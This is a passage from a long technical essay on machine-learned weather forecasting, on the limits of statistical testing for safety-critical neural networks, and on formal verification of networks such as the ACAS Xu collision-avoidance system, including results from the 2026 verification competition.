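A physics-based model that takes ten-minute steps needs 1,440 steps for a ten-day forecast, and has to run every scheme in every column. The network needs only 40 passes of multiplication and addition, which modern chips do very fast. The US learned model, AIGFS, finishes a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3% of the computing that its physics-based counterpart uses, although TechSpot points out that the energy savings don't include the energy used in training. ECMWF says its own learned model uses up to 1,000 times less energy than its physics-based one.

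### Scores in 2026

Google DeepMind's 2023 model, GraphCast, made forecasters take machine learning seriously. It beat ECMWF's best single forecast on more than 90% of 1,380 measures, and in 2024 its successor, GenCast, beat ECMWF's ensemble on 97.2% of 1,320 (Lee, 2026, *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나*). The developers ran both comparisons themselves.

Forecasters usually score an ensemble with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For members xᵢ and an outcome y it is

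CRPS = mean |xᵢ − y| − ½ mean |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where the second mean covers all pairs, including each member with itself. Suppose the temperature turns out to be 30°C. Two members at 28°C and 32°C score 2 − 1 = 1, while two members at 28°C score 2. Lower is better, so the score rewards an ensemble for being close to the truth and for spreading out when it is uncertain.

ECMWF's comparisons mostly favour its learned system, AIFS. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS was 12 to 24 hours ahead of the IFS in the medium range in tests on 2023 weather, so its six-day forecast was about as good as an IFS forecast for five to five and a half days ahead. ECMWF reports that the ensemble version improved some scores by up to 25% but was worse for temperature at 100 hPa, about 16 km up. The second version, introduced in May 2026, also forecasts waves, and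 ECMWF reports that its wave-height errors are about 10% lower than those of the newest IFS.

The results at weather stations are less clear. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) found that the raw IFS ensemble outperformed the raw AIFS at all lead times. Weather services normally correct raw forecasts statistically. After correction, AIFS did better in the tropics, while the IFS usually still did better further north. With one of the two correction methods tested, the overall gap was under 3% at one day and almost zero at ten days.

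Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, seems to be the most accurate global system. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the new AIFS ensemble over six weeks of that summer and found that its CRPS was about 10% lower in the upper air during the first forecast week. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues work at Google, and they caution against reading too much into six weeks. Their model also gained about six hours of forecast range over its predecessor, published little more than a year earlier, whereas forecasting traditionally gained about a day per decade.

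Hurricane tracks provide more independent evidence. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports that by September 2026, Google's model had predicted that year's tracks more accurately than any other publicly available guidance, including the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts.

In December 2025, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) introduced learned models that it built by training GraphCast further on its own analyses. The learned ensemble extends useful forecasts by 18 to 24 hours compared with the physics-based one, but a 62-member ensemble combining the two beats either alone in early tests (insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025)). The physics-based model must therefore still contain information that the learned one lacks.

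### Record-breaking heat

Average scores depend mostly on ordinary weather, but people need forecasts most when the weather is extreme. Lee reports that a May 2026 study in *Science Advances* found that ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast consistently beat GraphCast and two Chinese models, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, on record heat, cold and wind.

Wessel and colleagues object that this compares two different kinds of forecast. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38°C or 42°C, and the local record is 41°C. The single forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40°C, so a network trained to minimise that error won't forecast a record, even though a record has a 50% chance. A single physics-based run produces one possible outcome, not the average, so it will sometimes forecast 42°C.

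They therefore compared ensembles over all land areas in 2022. A temperature counted as a record if it exceeded every ERA5 temperature for the same place, month and hour from 1979 to 2017. They measured how often a record was hotter than every member of the ensemble. They also calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 for none).

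| Ensemble | Records hotter than every member | Improvement in Brier score over the IFS at three days |
|---|---|---|
| IFS | 39–45% | n/a |
| IFS with statistical correction | 9–16% | 14% |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% |

The corrected IFS missed about as few records as the learned ensembles. Much of the raw model's trouble therefore came from too little spread, a known fault that forecasters can adjust for. However, the correction made the IFS predict records too often, and the learned models still gave better probabilities.

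This is good evidence that learned ensembles can forecast record heat, but the size of their lead depends on which dataset is used as the truth. ERA5 contained about 620,000 records for 2022 and ECMWF's operational analyses about 800,000, but only 317,000 were in both. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5, most of the learned models' advantage disappeared, and at some hours the IFS gave better probabilities. The learned models again did better than the IFS when scored against weather station observations, but they still missed about half of the station records completely, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

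### Storms stronger than any in the training data

A weather event that sets a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in the network's training data. A temperature of 42°C would be extraordinary in Brussels, but the network also trained on data from Baghdad, where it is ordinary. To test whether a model can predict events stronger than any it was trained on, researchers have to remove the strongest events in every region from the training data and train it again.

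Sun and colleagues (2025) removed tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above (winds of at least 178 km/h) from the training data of FourCastNet, an early learned model, then tested it on Category 5 storms (at least 252 km/h). The network could not forecast these storms accurately, but its scores for ordinary weather were about the same as before, so the usual scores would not have revealed the weakness. When they removed the strong storms from only one ocean basin, the network kept some skill there, probably because it had trained on similar storms elsewhere. FourCastNet produces single forecasts and is several generations old, so newer ensembles might do better on the same test.

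The newer models have improved at predicting where strong storms go. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* that FGN, the network behind WeatherNext 2, gave the true position a higher probability than the IFS ensemble did for about 90% of 41 hurricane-strength storms in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both underestimated the strongest winds, while the IFS stayed within 10% of the analysis. Cyclone winds are even weaker in ERA5, so the networks may have learned this error from their training data.

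Other tests found the same weakness. Researchers at the University at Albany checked Google's cyclone model on 385 storms and found that it beat NOAA's hurricane models at forecasts one to five days ahead. But it tended to underestimate peak intensity, and its range of possible outcomes was too narrow (商傳媒, *實測 Google 颶風 AI 模型 美大學研究證實預測力超越官方*, 2026). Dacre, Charlton-Perez and colleagues followed more than 1,000 storms outside the tropics and found that seven learned models matched the IFS on tracks but had a persistent bias in intensity (*Northern Hemisphere Midlatitude Cyclone Intensity Biases in Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models*, 2026). A forecast with a good track but winds that are too weak could be dangerous for someone deciding whether to evacuate.

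### Blurred maps and missing butterflies

Training for the lowest squared error also blurs forecast maps. If a storm could be in either of two places, the model predicts the average, a weak storm smeared across both. NOAA's AIGFS had this problem. In July 2026 the agency replaced the squared error at each grid point with a measure based on patterns of different sizes, which reduced the blurring and improved forecasts of cyclone intensity, according to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026).

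Ensembles trained on CRPS avoid most of the blurring because each member can be sharp. But WeatherNext 3's training scores each place and time separately, so a member can have the right range of values at every point and still look wrong as a map. Rasp and colleagues found faint hexagons in its rainfall, which reflect the network's internal mesh, and sudden jumps every six hours in its temperature forecasts for weather stations. Most users rely on probabilities calculated over the whole ensemble, where both faults largely disappear.

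Physical balance is harder to judge by eye. Away from the equator and the ground, the pressure and rotation terms nearly cancel in each of the equations for u and v, so the wind depends closely on the pressure pattern. In the middle latitudes, a pressure difference of 1 hPa over 100 km corresponds to a wind of about 8 m/s. A physics-based model keeps wind and pressure consistent by solving the equations, but a network learns only from examples. Nothing in FGN's training directly rewards the right combination of wind and pressure. Even so, after allowing for FGN's winds being too weak, Chalumeau and colleagues found that its cyclones reproduced the relationship between the two well.

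Typical learned models also lack the butterfly effect, which is a more serious violation of physical expectations. In the real atmosphere and in physics-based models, tiny disturbances grow extremely fast and eventually affect large weather systems, but Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found no such growth in the learned models. They also trained a network to run the weather backwards, and it remained skilful for 6.5 days into the past. Physics-based equations fail almost at once when run in reverse, because friction and mixing destroy information.

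They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast processes. A network can learn the average effect of those processes without the errors they generate, which may be partly why it forecasts so well. The version of Pangu-Weather with 24-hour time steps was skilful for 9.3 days and had no butterfly effect, while the version with one-hour steps behaved more like a physics-based model but was skilful for only 2 days. Some of that drop may come from taking 24 times as many steps, each with its own error. Still, if the explanation is right, forecasters can't assume that a more physically realistic network is more accurate.

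### Running both systems

Forecasters have partly replaced the lost evidence by checking results regularly. ECMWF publishes a yearly evaluation of its forecasts, and the company Brightband scores learned and physics-based models every day on a public leaderboard, *Operational WeatherBench*. These checks quickly show how well a model performs on average, but they reveal much less about rare failures.

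ECMWF and NOAA also keep their physics-based models running alongside the learned ones, so a forecaster can compare the two before issuing a warning. Google tells WeatherNext users to rely on official agencies for warnings that protect life and property.

An early fault in AIFS shows why this checking matters. Soon after the system entered service in February 2025, blobs of rain appeared on its maps far from any real weather system. ECMWF (2026) called the fault "rain pox" and traced it to an IFS update that had changed the soil moisture in the starting conditions. In reality, rain mostly determines soil moisture, but the network had learned an unphysical relationship between the two, so wetter or drier soil could produce false rain. ECMWF corrected the starting conditions and retrained the network to give soil moisture less weight.

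This was distribution shift, caused by an upgrade to the model that supplied the network's input. Nobody had listed the fault beforehand, but people could see it on a map, find the cause and fix it. Developers now prepare for such changes. When ECMWF updated the IFS in May 2026, it upgraded AIFS at the same time, and Google trained WeatherNext 3 on data from the new version, including several months of trial output.

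### If the physics-based model were retired

Learned models need little computing power and usually score better than physics-based models, but they still depend on them. AIFS, the NOAA models and WeatherNext 3 were trained on analyses that a physics-based model helped to produce, and they start each forecast from such an analysis. If the physics-based models were switched off, they would stop working within hours. ERA6, the successor to ERA5, is another physics-based reanalysis, and ECMWF expects to publish its first part towards the end of 2027 (*ERA6 reanalysis is in production* (2026)).

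Researchers are trying to remove this dependence. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) describes progress at ECMWF on a network that forecasts directly from observations. Rasp and colleagues write that most global models of this kind are not yet in operation or have coarser grids than physics-based ones. WeatherNext 3 uses raw satellite images and station readings, but only in addition to analyses. When its developers trained it on station readings, its temperature forecasts were badly biased in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They fixed this by filling the gaps with values from the analyses.

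If the physics-based model were retired, forecasters could still score forecasts against weather stations and balloons, which don't depend on it, and would still notice a general decline in accuracy. But they would lose the independent forecast that might warn them about an unprecedented storm, and the instruments can only confirm a forecasting error afterwards. They would also lose the extra accuracy that NOAA gets from combining the two ensembles.

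Weather services could save much of the computing by using the physics-based model only for the short forecasts that feed each analysis and leaving the longer ones to the networks. That would preserve the starting conditions and the supply of training data. However, forecasters would have no physics-based forecast to compare with the learned one several days ahead, when they still have time to plan an evacuation.

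## Can testing replace the lost evidence?

Weather forecasters get a new test of their models every day, and developers of other learned models can also run many tests before release. Testing treats a system as a black box, so it works on a learned model as well as on conventional code. The assurance it provides depends on how many independent trials developers can run and how closely those trials match real use.

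### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper limit on p, engineers look for the value at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of about 1% after 300 failure-free trials. If the true rate were higher, the system would have had more than a 95% chance of failing at least once during the test.

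Aviation's limit for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. If each hour counts as a trial, engineers need 3 billion failure-free hours to show that a system meets this limit, or about 342,000 years of testing on one unit. Testing a thousand units in parallel would still take 342 years. The limit isn't excessive, though. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that only just met it would have about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*.

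The target for cars is less demanding but still very hard to test. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a developer would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

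A car exactly as safe as a human driver has only a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires driving 275 million miles without a death, and a car twice as safe has a 22% chance. Kalra and Paddock calculate that the fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing a real improvement of 20%. Cars that already carry passengers can accumulate miles faster, but they provide that evidence only after launch.

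### Why shortcuts don't reach a billion hours

One way to get more out of each hour of testing is to fix every fault the tests reveal, plot how the failure rate falls, and extrapolate. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They assumed the trend would continue until each program had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing in a ten-hour mission. Finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach that target would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

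Testing takes this long because it finds the frequent faults early and leaves the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Another shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in 100 million hours. But the versions may share mistakes. If the true rate of joint failure were one in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably reveal none, and engineers who assumed independence would think the system over 300 times safer than it was. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which 27 separately written versions failed together much more often than independence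 would predict. Neural networks trained on the same data would probably share weaknesses too, because their examples have the same gaps.

Littlewood and Strigini show the difficulty in another way. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for t hours without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it runs for another s hours is

t / (t + s)

The observer can therefore give only even odds that the program will run for as long again. Someone who claims after 1,000 hours of testing that the program will probably run for a million more must have believed nearly that much before the test began.

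Testing alone can't justify such a claim, so most of the confidence has to come from evidence about the design. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that design evidence can provide enough confidence either. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, and engineers know nothing else about it, the expected chance of success next time is 11/12, well short of near-certainty. Aviation relies on design evidence anyway, but there is much less of it for a learned model, so testing would have to support more of the argument than it does for conventional software.

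### Adding prior evidence

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with the test results. But the calculation normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Engineers rarely know enough to justify one, and when tests produce few or no failures, a prior chosen for convenience can determine the answer.

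Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. In their main example, engineers are 90% confident before road testing that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. Many distributions fit that statement. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. If the test produces no deaths, this worst case puts a 90% probability on the design goal ε and 10% on a rate just above the claimed limit p. After n miles, the confidence that the car meets the limit is

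0.9e^(−εn) / (0.9e^(−εn) + 0.1e^(−pn))

With p set to the human death rate, confidence reaches 95% after 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. If the engineers are only 10% confident at the start, they need 476 million miles. The method never supports a claim that the car is safer than the design goal, however far it drives, because the prior evidence doesn't support one.

The saving therefore depends on whether the engineers can justify their 90% starting confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the engineers might be able to if the car has a simple safety system, without machine learning, that can stop it. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods. For a network with no such backup, a much lower starting confidence seems appropriate.

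### Coverage of neurons

Developers also need to know whether their tests are varied enough. They can't use structural coverage to check this for a network, which has almost no branches and performs the same multiplications and additions on every input, only with different numbers.

Researchers have proposed replacements based on those numbers. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. A stricter version divides each neuron's usual range of outputs into bands and counts how many bands the tests reach. Other measures use combinations of neurons, or how far a test's internal values are from those the training examples produced.

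These measures can distinguish between test sets, but a test set with a higher score doesn't necessarily find more faults. A few dozen tests might activate each of 1,000 neurons at least once while leaving almost all of the neurons' 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible on–off patterns untested.

In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues generated test inputs designed to increase neuron coverage. They found that higher coverage led to fewer detected defects and less natural inputs. This is a serious problem for neuron coverage as a target, though it doesn't rule out the other measures. None of these measures has the link to written requirements that makes structural coverage useful in aviation.

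### What statistical guarantees deliver

A network that fails fairly often can still be good enough, so developers need bounds that allow for some failures. Hoeffding's inequality provides one. If a fixed network gets a fraction e of n independent test cases wrong, then with 95% confidence its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln 20 / 2n)

The detector of "no entry" signs in Pai's example could miss up to about 12% of images and still meet its safety target. If it misses 10% of 5,000 test images, the square-root term is 0.017, so the upper bound on its miss rate is 11.7% and the network passes. The images have to be independent, which means they must come from 5,000 separate encounters with signs, not from a few hundred encounters filmed many times.

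Testing works well unless the reliability target is strict. To show with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most one in a million above the observed rate, a developer using Hoeffding's inequality would need about 1.5 trillion tests. At the same confidence, the rule of three needs only 3 million tests to show that the failure rate is below one in a million, but it applies only if none of them fail.

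A generalisation bound limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than on the examples it has already seen. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one for a fresh test set. A bound based on the training data must be looser, because training chose the network for its performance on those examples. The simplest such bound adds the logarithm of the number of possible networks to ln 20. For a network with a million weights, each stored in 8 bits, that logarithm is about 5.5 million. Even with a million training examples, the margin exceeds 100 percentage points, which makes the bound useless. Tighter bounds exist, but a fresh test set is usually more informative. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds and has funded research into practical ways to demonstrate them, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report.

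Conformal prediction gives a guarantee about the next prediction rather than about the average error rate. Suppose a developer runs an inertial network on 99 new windows of motion and sorts its errors from smallest to largest. The next window's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th error. If the 95th error is 8 cm, the developer can attach a margin of 8 cm to the next prediction. The guarantee requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution or how the network works.

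However, the 95% is an average over all inputs. If 90% of windows contain ordinary walking and the margin always covers them, it could fail on half of the remaining windows and still reach 95% overall. The method also needs at least 9,999,999 calibration examples to produce a margin that fails only once in 10 million predictions.

Some methods extend what testing can show by assuming a shape for the distribution of results. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose certifying networks with a tool that adds random disturbances to an input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer. The tool fits a bell curve to these values to estimate how often the network would fail. On small collision-avoidance networks, the estimates were within 1% of exact calculations and took minutes instead of hours. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell curve doesn't fit in every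 application, and that the result depends on how the tool samples its inputs.

### When the inputs or the network change

All of these guarantees assume that future inputs will resemble the test sample. The altitude network, for example, fails only on extremely hot days. A northern airline that sees such days on one flight in 10,000 would have a 74% chance of finding no failures in 3,000 randomly chosen test flights. The rule of three would then give an upper bound of one failure in 1,000 flights, which is correct for that airline. At an airline in the Gulf, the same network would fail on one flight in 50, which is 20 times the bound.

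If engineers know how the new conditions differ from the old, they can calculate a limit on how much the failure rate could rise. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in the new conditions as in the old, the failure rate can't be more than w times as high. In the Gulf, w is about 200. This method gives no limit for inputs that never occurred in the old conditions.

Test results can mislead even when the location stays the same, because successive trials are often related. A car that drives all week in dry weather covers many miles in similar conditions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) compared models that assume independent trials with models that don't. Assuming independence gave the most optimistic result. Without that assumption, in the worst case, a long failure-free run eventually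 reduced confidence in the software, because easy conditions became a more likely explanation for the lack of failures.

They also found that vague records can make a system look safer. In a hypothetical case, a safety monitor made about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. Restoring the earlier confidence took about 10 trillion further correct decisions when the analysis distinguished false alarms from missed dangers, but only about a thousandth as many when it ignored the type of mistake.

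Retraining also weakens the evidence, by an amount that depends on how sure the engineers are that the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has completed its required 69 million miles and then receives an update. If the engineers are certain of this, they need no further miles. If they are 99% sure, they need 19 million more, or about ten months of driving by Kalra and Paddock's fleet. If they are 80% sure, they need 170 million more, over twice the original requirement. With that fleet, a company that retrains every month could not finish either of these longer tests before releasing the next version.

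### Where testing is enough

Testing works well when the target is modest. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 1.6 million miles without a crash would show that a car crashes no more often than human drivers do, and that 3.9 million miles without an injury would do the same for injuries. Their 100 cars could drive the first distance in one month and the second in two. For vehicles on farms or industrial sites, where the target might be one failure in 1,000 miles, the rule of three requires only 3,000 failure-free miles.

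Testing also works when each trial is quick and the system acts rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate the average test time needed to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. The average is over a million years if the system handles ten inputs a second and is tested in real time, but only 16 days if it handles one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. They caution that systems with such infrequent inputs usually take longer to run, and that someone also has to decide whether each output is right.

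The altitude tool avoids that last problem because the performance model can check every answer automatically. Its developers could run 3 million cases and, if none failed, claim a failure rate below one in a million recommendations. That claim would require the cases to match the flights airlines make and the performance model to be correct.

As computing gets cheaper, the reliability of the checking matters more than the number of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make this point in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier argument. If there is a 1% chance that the test software overlooks a whole class of failures, running another billion tests with it won't remove that doubt.

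Before developers count simulated trials towards a safety target, they need to show that the simulator reproduces the conditions that cause failures, which they can do only by comparing it with real failures. The Delft team's simulator predicted lap times better than crashes, so a million simulated laps would have been better evidence of speed than of safety.

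## What can be proved about a neural network?

Formal verification checks every input in a stated range at once, whereas a test checks only one. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which researchers still use to compare verification tools.

ACAS Xu gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (no turn is needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, both aircraft's speeds, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The designers calculated the expected penalty for each piece of advice in advance, balancing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts, and stored the penalties in lookup tables. In flight, the computer finds the nearest stored situation and chooses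 the advice with the lowest penalty.

ACAS-Xu has five lookup tables, one for each possible previous advice, and each covers nearly 90 million situations (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026, *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*). The tables take up more than 2 GB. The latest flight management computers from GE Aerospace have only 512 MB of memory (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*).

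Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied a prototype with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each has 300 neurons of a common type called a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

The standard in force, EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), still uses optimised lookup tables rather than neural networks.

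### The ten properties

*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that compressed networks performed as well as the original table in simulated encounters. But simulations can't rule out a fault between the simulated cases. Katz and colleagues built a tool called Reluplex that looks for any input that would make a network violate a written property. If it finds one, engineers can run the network on that input to confirm the violation. If it establishes that no such input exists, it has proved the property. Katz and colleagues used it to check ten properties.

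| Property | Networks checked | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a distant and much slower intruder, the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | Proved for all | 11 hours |
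| With a nearby intruder approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | n/a |
| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| The advice is consistent in a particular region (three properties) | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |

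The 35 networks that violated the second property were behaving acceptably. They are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away, and the researchers hadn't allowed for this when they wrote the property. The other violation was a real disagreement with the lookup table, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

The networks can satisfy many of these properties and still differ greatly from the tables. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the networks with the tables and found that they agreed with 92–99% of the "clear of conflict" entries but only 57–70% of the entries that call for a turn. Some disagreements may be minor, such as a strong turn instead of a weak one in the same direction. But a proof that a network never advises "clear of conflict" with an intruder directly ahead doesn't establish that it advises the correct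 turn. Boniol and colleagues instead propose compressing the tables with decision diagrams, which reproduce every entry's advice exactly.

### Bounding two neurons by hand

To prove a property, a verification tool needs limits on the network's output for a whole range of inputs. A network with two ReLU neurons, similar to an example that Katz and colleagues use, is small enough to work through by hand:

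a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x), y = a + b

Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method is to pass the interval through the network one step at a time. Both x and −x lie between −1 and 1, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1, and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property. The true maximum is 1 because a and b are never positive at the same time, but the method treats the two neurons as if they could vary independently.

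Splitting the input range into two cases solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, b is zero and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, a is zero and y is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so they prove the property.

A better bound can avoid the split. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. This gives

a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2

Adding the two cancels x and gives y ≤ 1. The straight lines work better than intervals because they preserve how each neuron depends on x. They are still approximate. At x = 0 both neurons output zero, but the lines allow each to reach 0.5, and in a deep network this slack builds up from layer to layer.

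Modern tools combine the two ideas in a method called branch and bound. The tool calculates bounds for the whole input range. If they are too loose to prove the property, it splits the range, or splits a neuron into its zero and positive cases, and calculates new bounds for each part. It keeps splitting the parts where it hasn't yet proved the property until none remain, it finds a violation or it runs out of time.

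### Why exact verification is hard

Once a tool has fixed whether each ReLU is in its zero or positive case, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find its largest and smallest outputs. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoided nearly all of them because, after it had split about 10% of the neurons by trying both cases, the bounds on the remaining neurons often determined their cases.

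No known method always avoids this explosion. Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete, which puts it in a large group of problems with no known fast general method. The easy part of the proof is that anyone given a violating input can check it quickly by running the network.

The other part shows that a ReLU network can represent a famous logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle lists conditions of the form "at least one of these three statements is true" and asks whether all the conditions can hold at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can check one condition:

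c = 1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The value of c is 0 if all three statements are false and 1 if any of them is true. When a statement is negated, the network uses 1 − q instead of q. It then adds up the results for all n conditions, and the verifier has to decide whether the total can reach n. Extra neurons keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. This is a worst-case result, and the networks people train are often much easier to verify.

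### The 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools in the annual verification contest. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, each made up of a network, a range of inputs, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 93.8% of them, proving that the property held in 1,982 cases and finding a violation in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 92.1%. Its developers created it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

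Three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu questions within the 116-second limit per question. In 2017, Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per proof of the first property, although some of the improvement since then comes from faster hardware.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| VGG16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
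| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 36 of 45 |

The size of a network doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to verify. VGG16 was the largest network in the contest, but some of its questions allowed only a single pixel to change. The transformers are much smaller, but they contain operations harder to bound than ReLUs, and the benchmark's designers had removed the easy questions. On the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found 36 violations, and no tool proved that any property held.

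Eight of the 13 tools also gave a wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed violation at least once. Agate did so 955 times, NeuralSAT 94 times and the winner once. Agate's count was partly due to a late bug in how it reported violations.

These counts probably miss some errors, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. They reject a claimed proof only if another tool finds a valid violation. The tool ACT claimed to have proved all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. The designers had removed most questions with violations that a search could find, so this benchmark was unlikely to reveal a false proof. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so there is reason to doubt its perfect score. Another tool, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its positive results as "high-confidence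 but unsound". The competition counted 204 of these results as verified.

Rounding is another source of error. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its results. Reluplex also rounds during its own calculations, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards don't guarantee a correct result. The competition's organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. A regulator could then rely on a simple checker instead of a complicated verifier.

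### Proofs about a whole control loop

A controller's individual commands can all look reasonable while the machine slowly drifts into danger, so engineers also need proofs about many steps in a row. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, describe each step as

next x = x + (F(x) + u(x) + ε) Δt

where x is the machine's state, F describes how the machine moves by itself, u is the network's command and ε is a disturbance, such as wind, from a stated set. In reachability analysis, a tool starts with a set of states and calculates a set that contains every possible next state. It repeats this up to a chosen time. If none of these sets includes an unsafe state, the machine is safe for that long.

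Suppose the hovering drone's controller has learned to command a velocity of −2x m/s when the drone is x metres to the right of its mark. The wind adds up to 0.5 m/s in either direction, and each step lasts 0.1 seconds. A drone that starts within 1 m of the mark is within 0.8 × 1 + 0.05 = 0.85 m after one step, and within 0.33 m after ten. But if the tool bounds the position and the command separately, it must include the impossible case of a drone that is 1 m to the right and is told to fly further right. The limit then grows to 1.25 m after one step and 7.5 m after ten, because the tool has lost the information that the command depends on the position, as happened with the two neurons in the earlier example.

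More precise methods avoid much of this growth, but the computation they need grows steeply with the number of state dimensions. Dividing each dimension into ten parts produces 100 boxes for two dimensions and a million for six. Akinwande and colleagues reduce the difficulty by also working backwards. Their tool calculates which states could lead to an unsafe one and checks that the machine can't start in any of them. It significantly outperformed earlier methods on their benchmarks.

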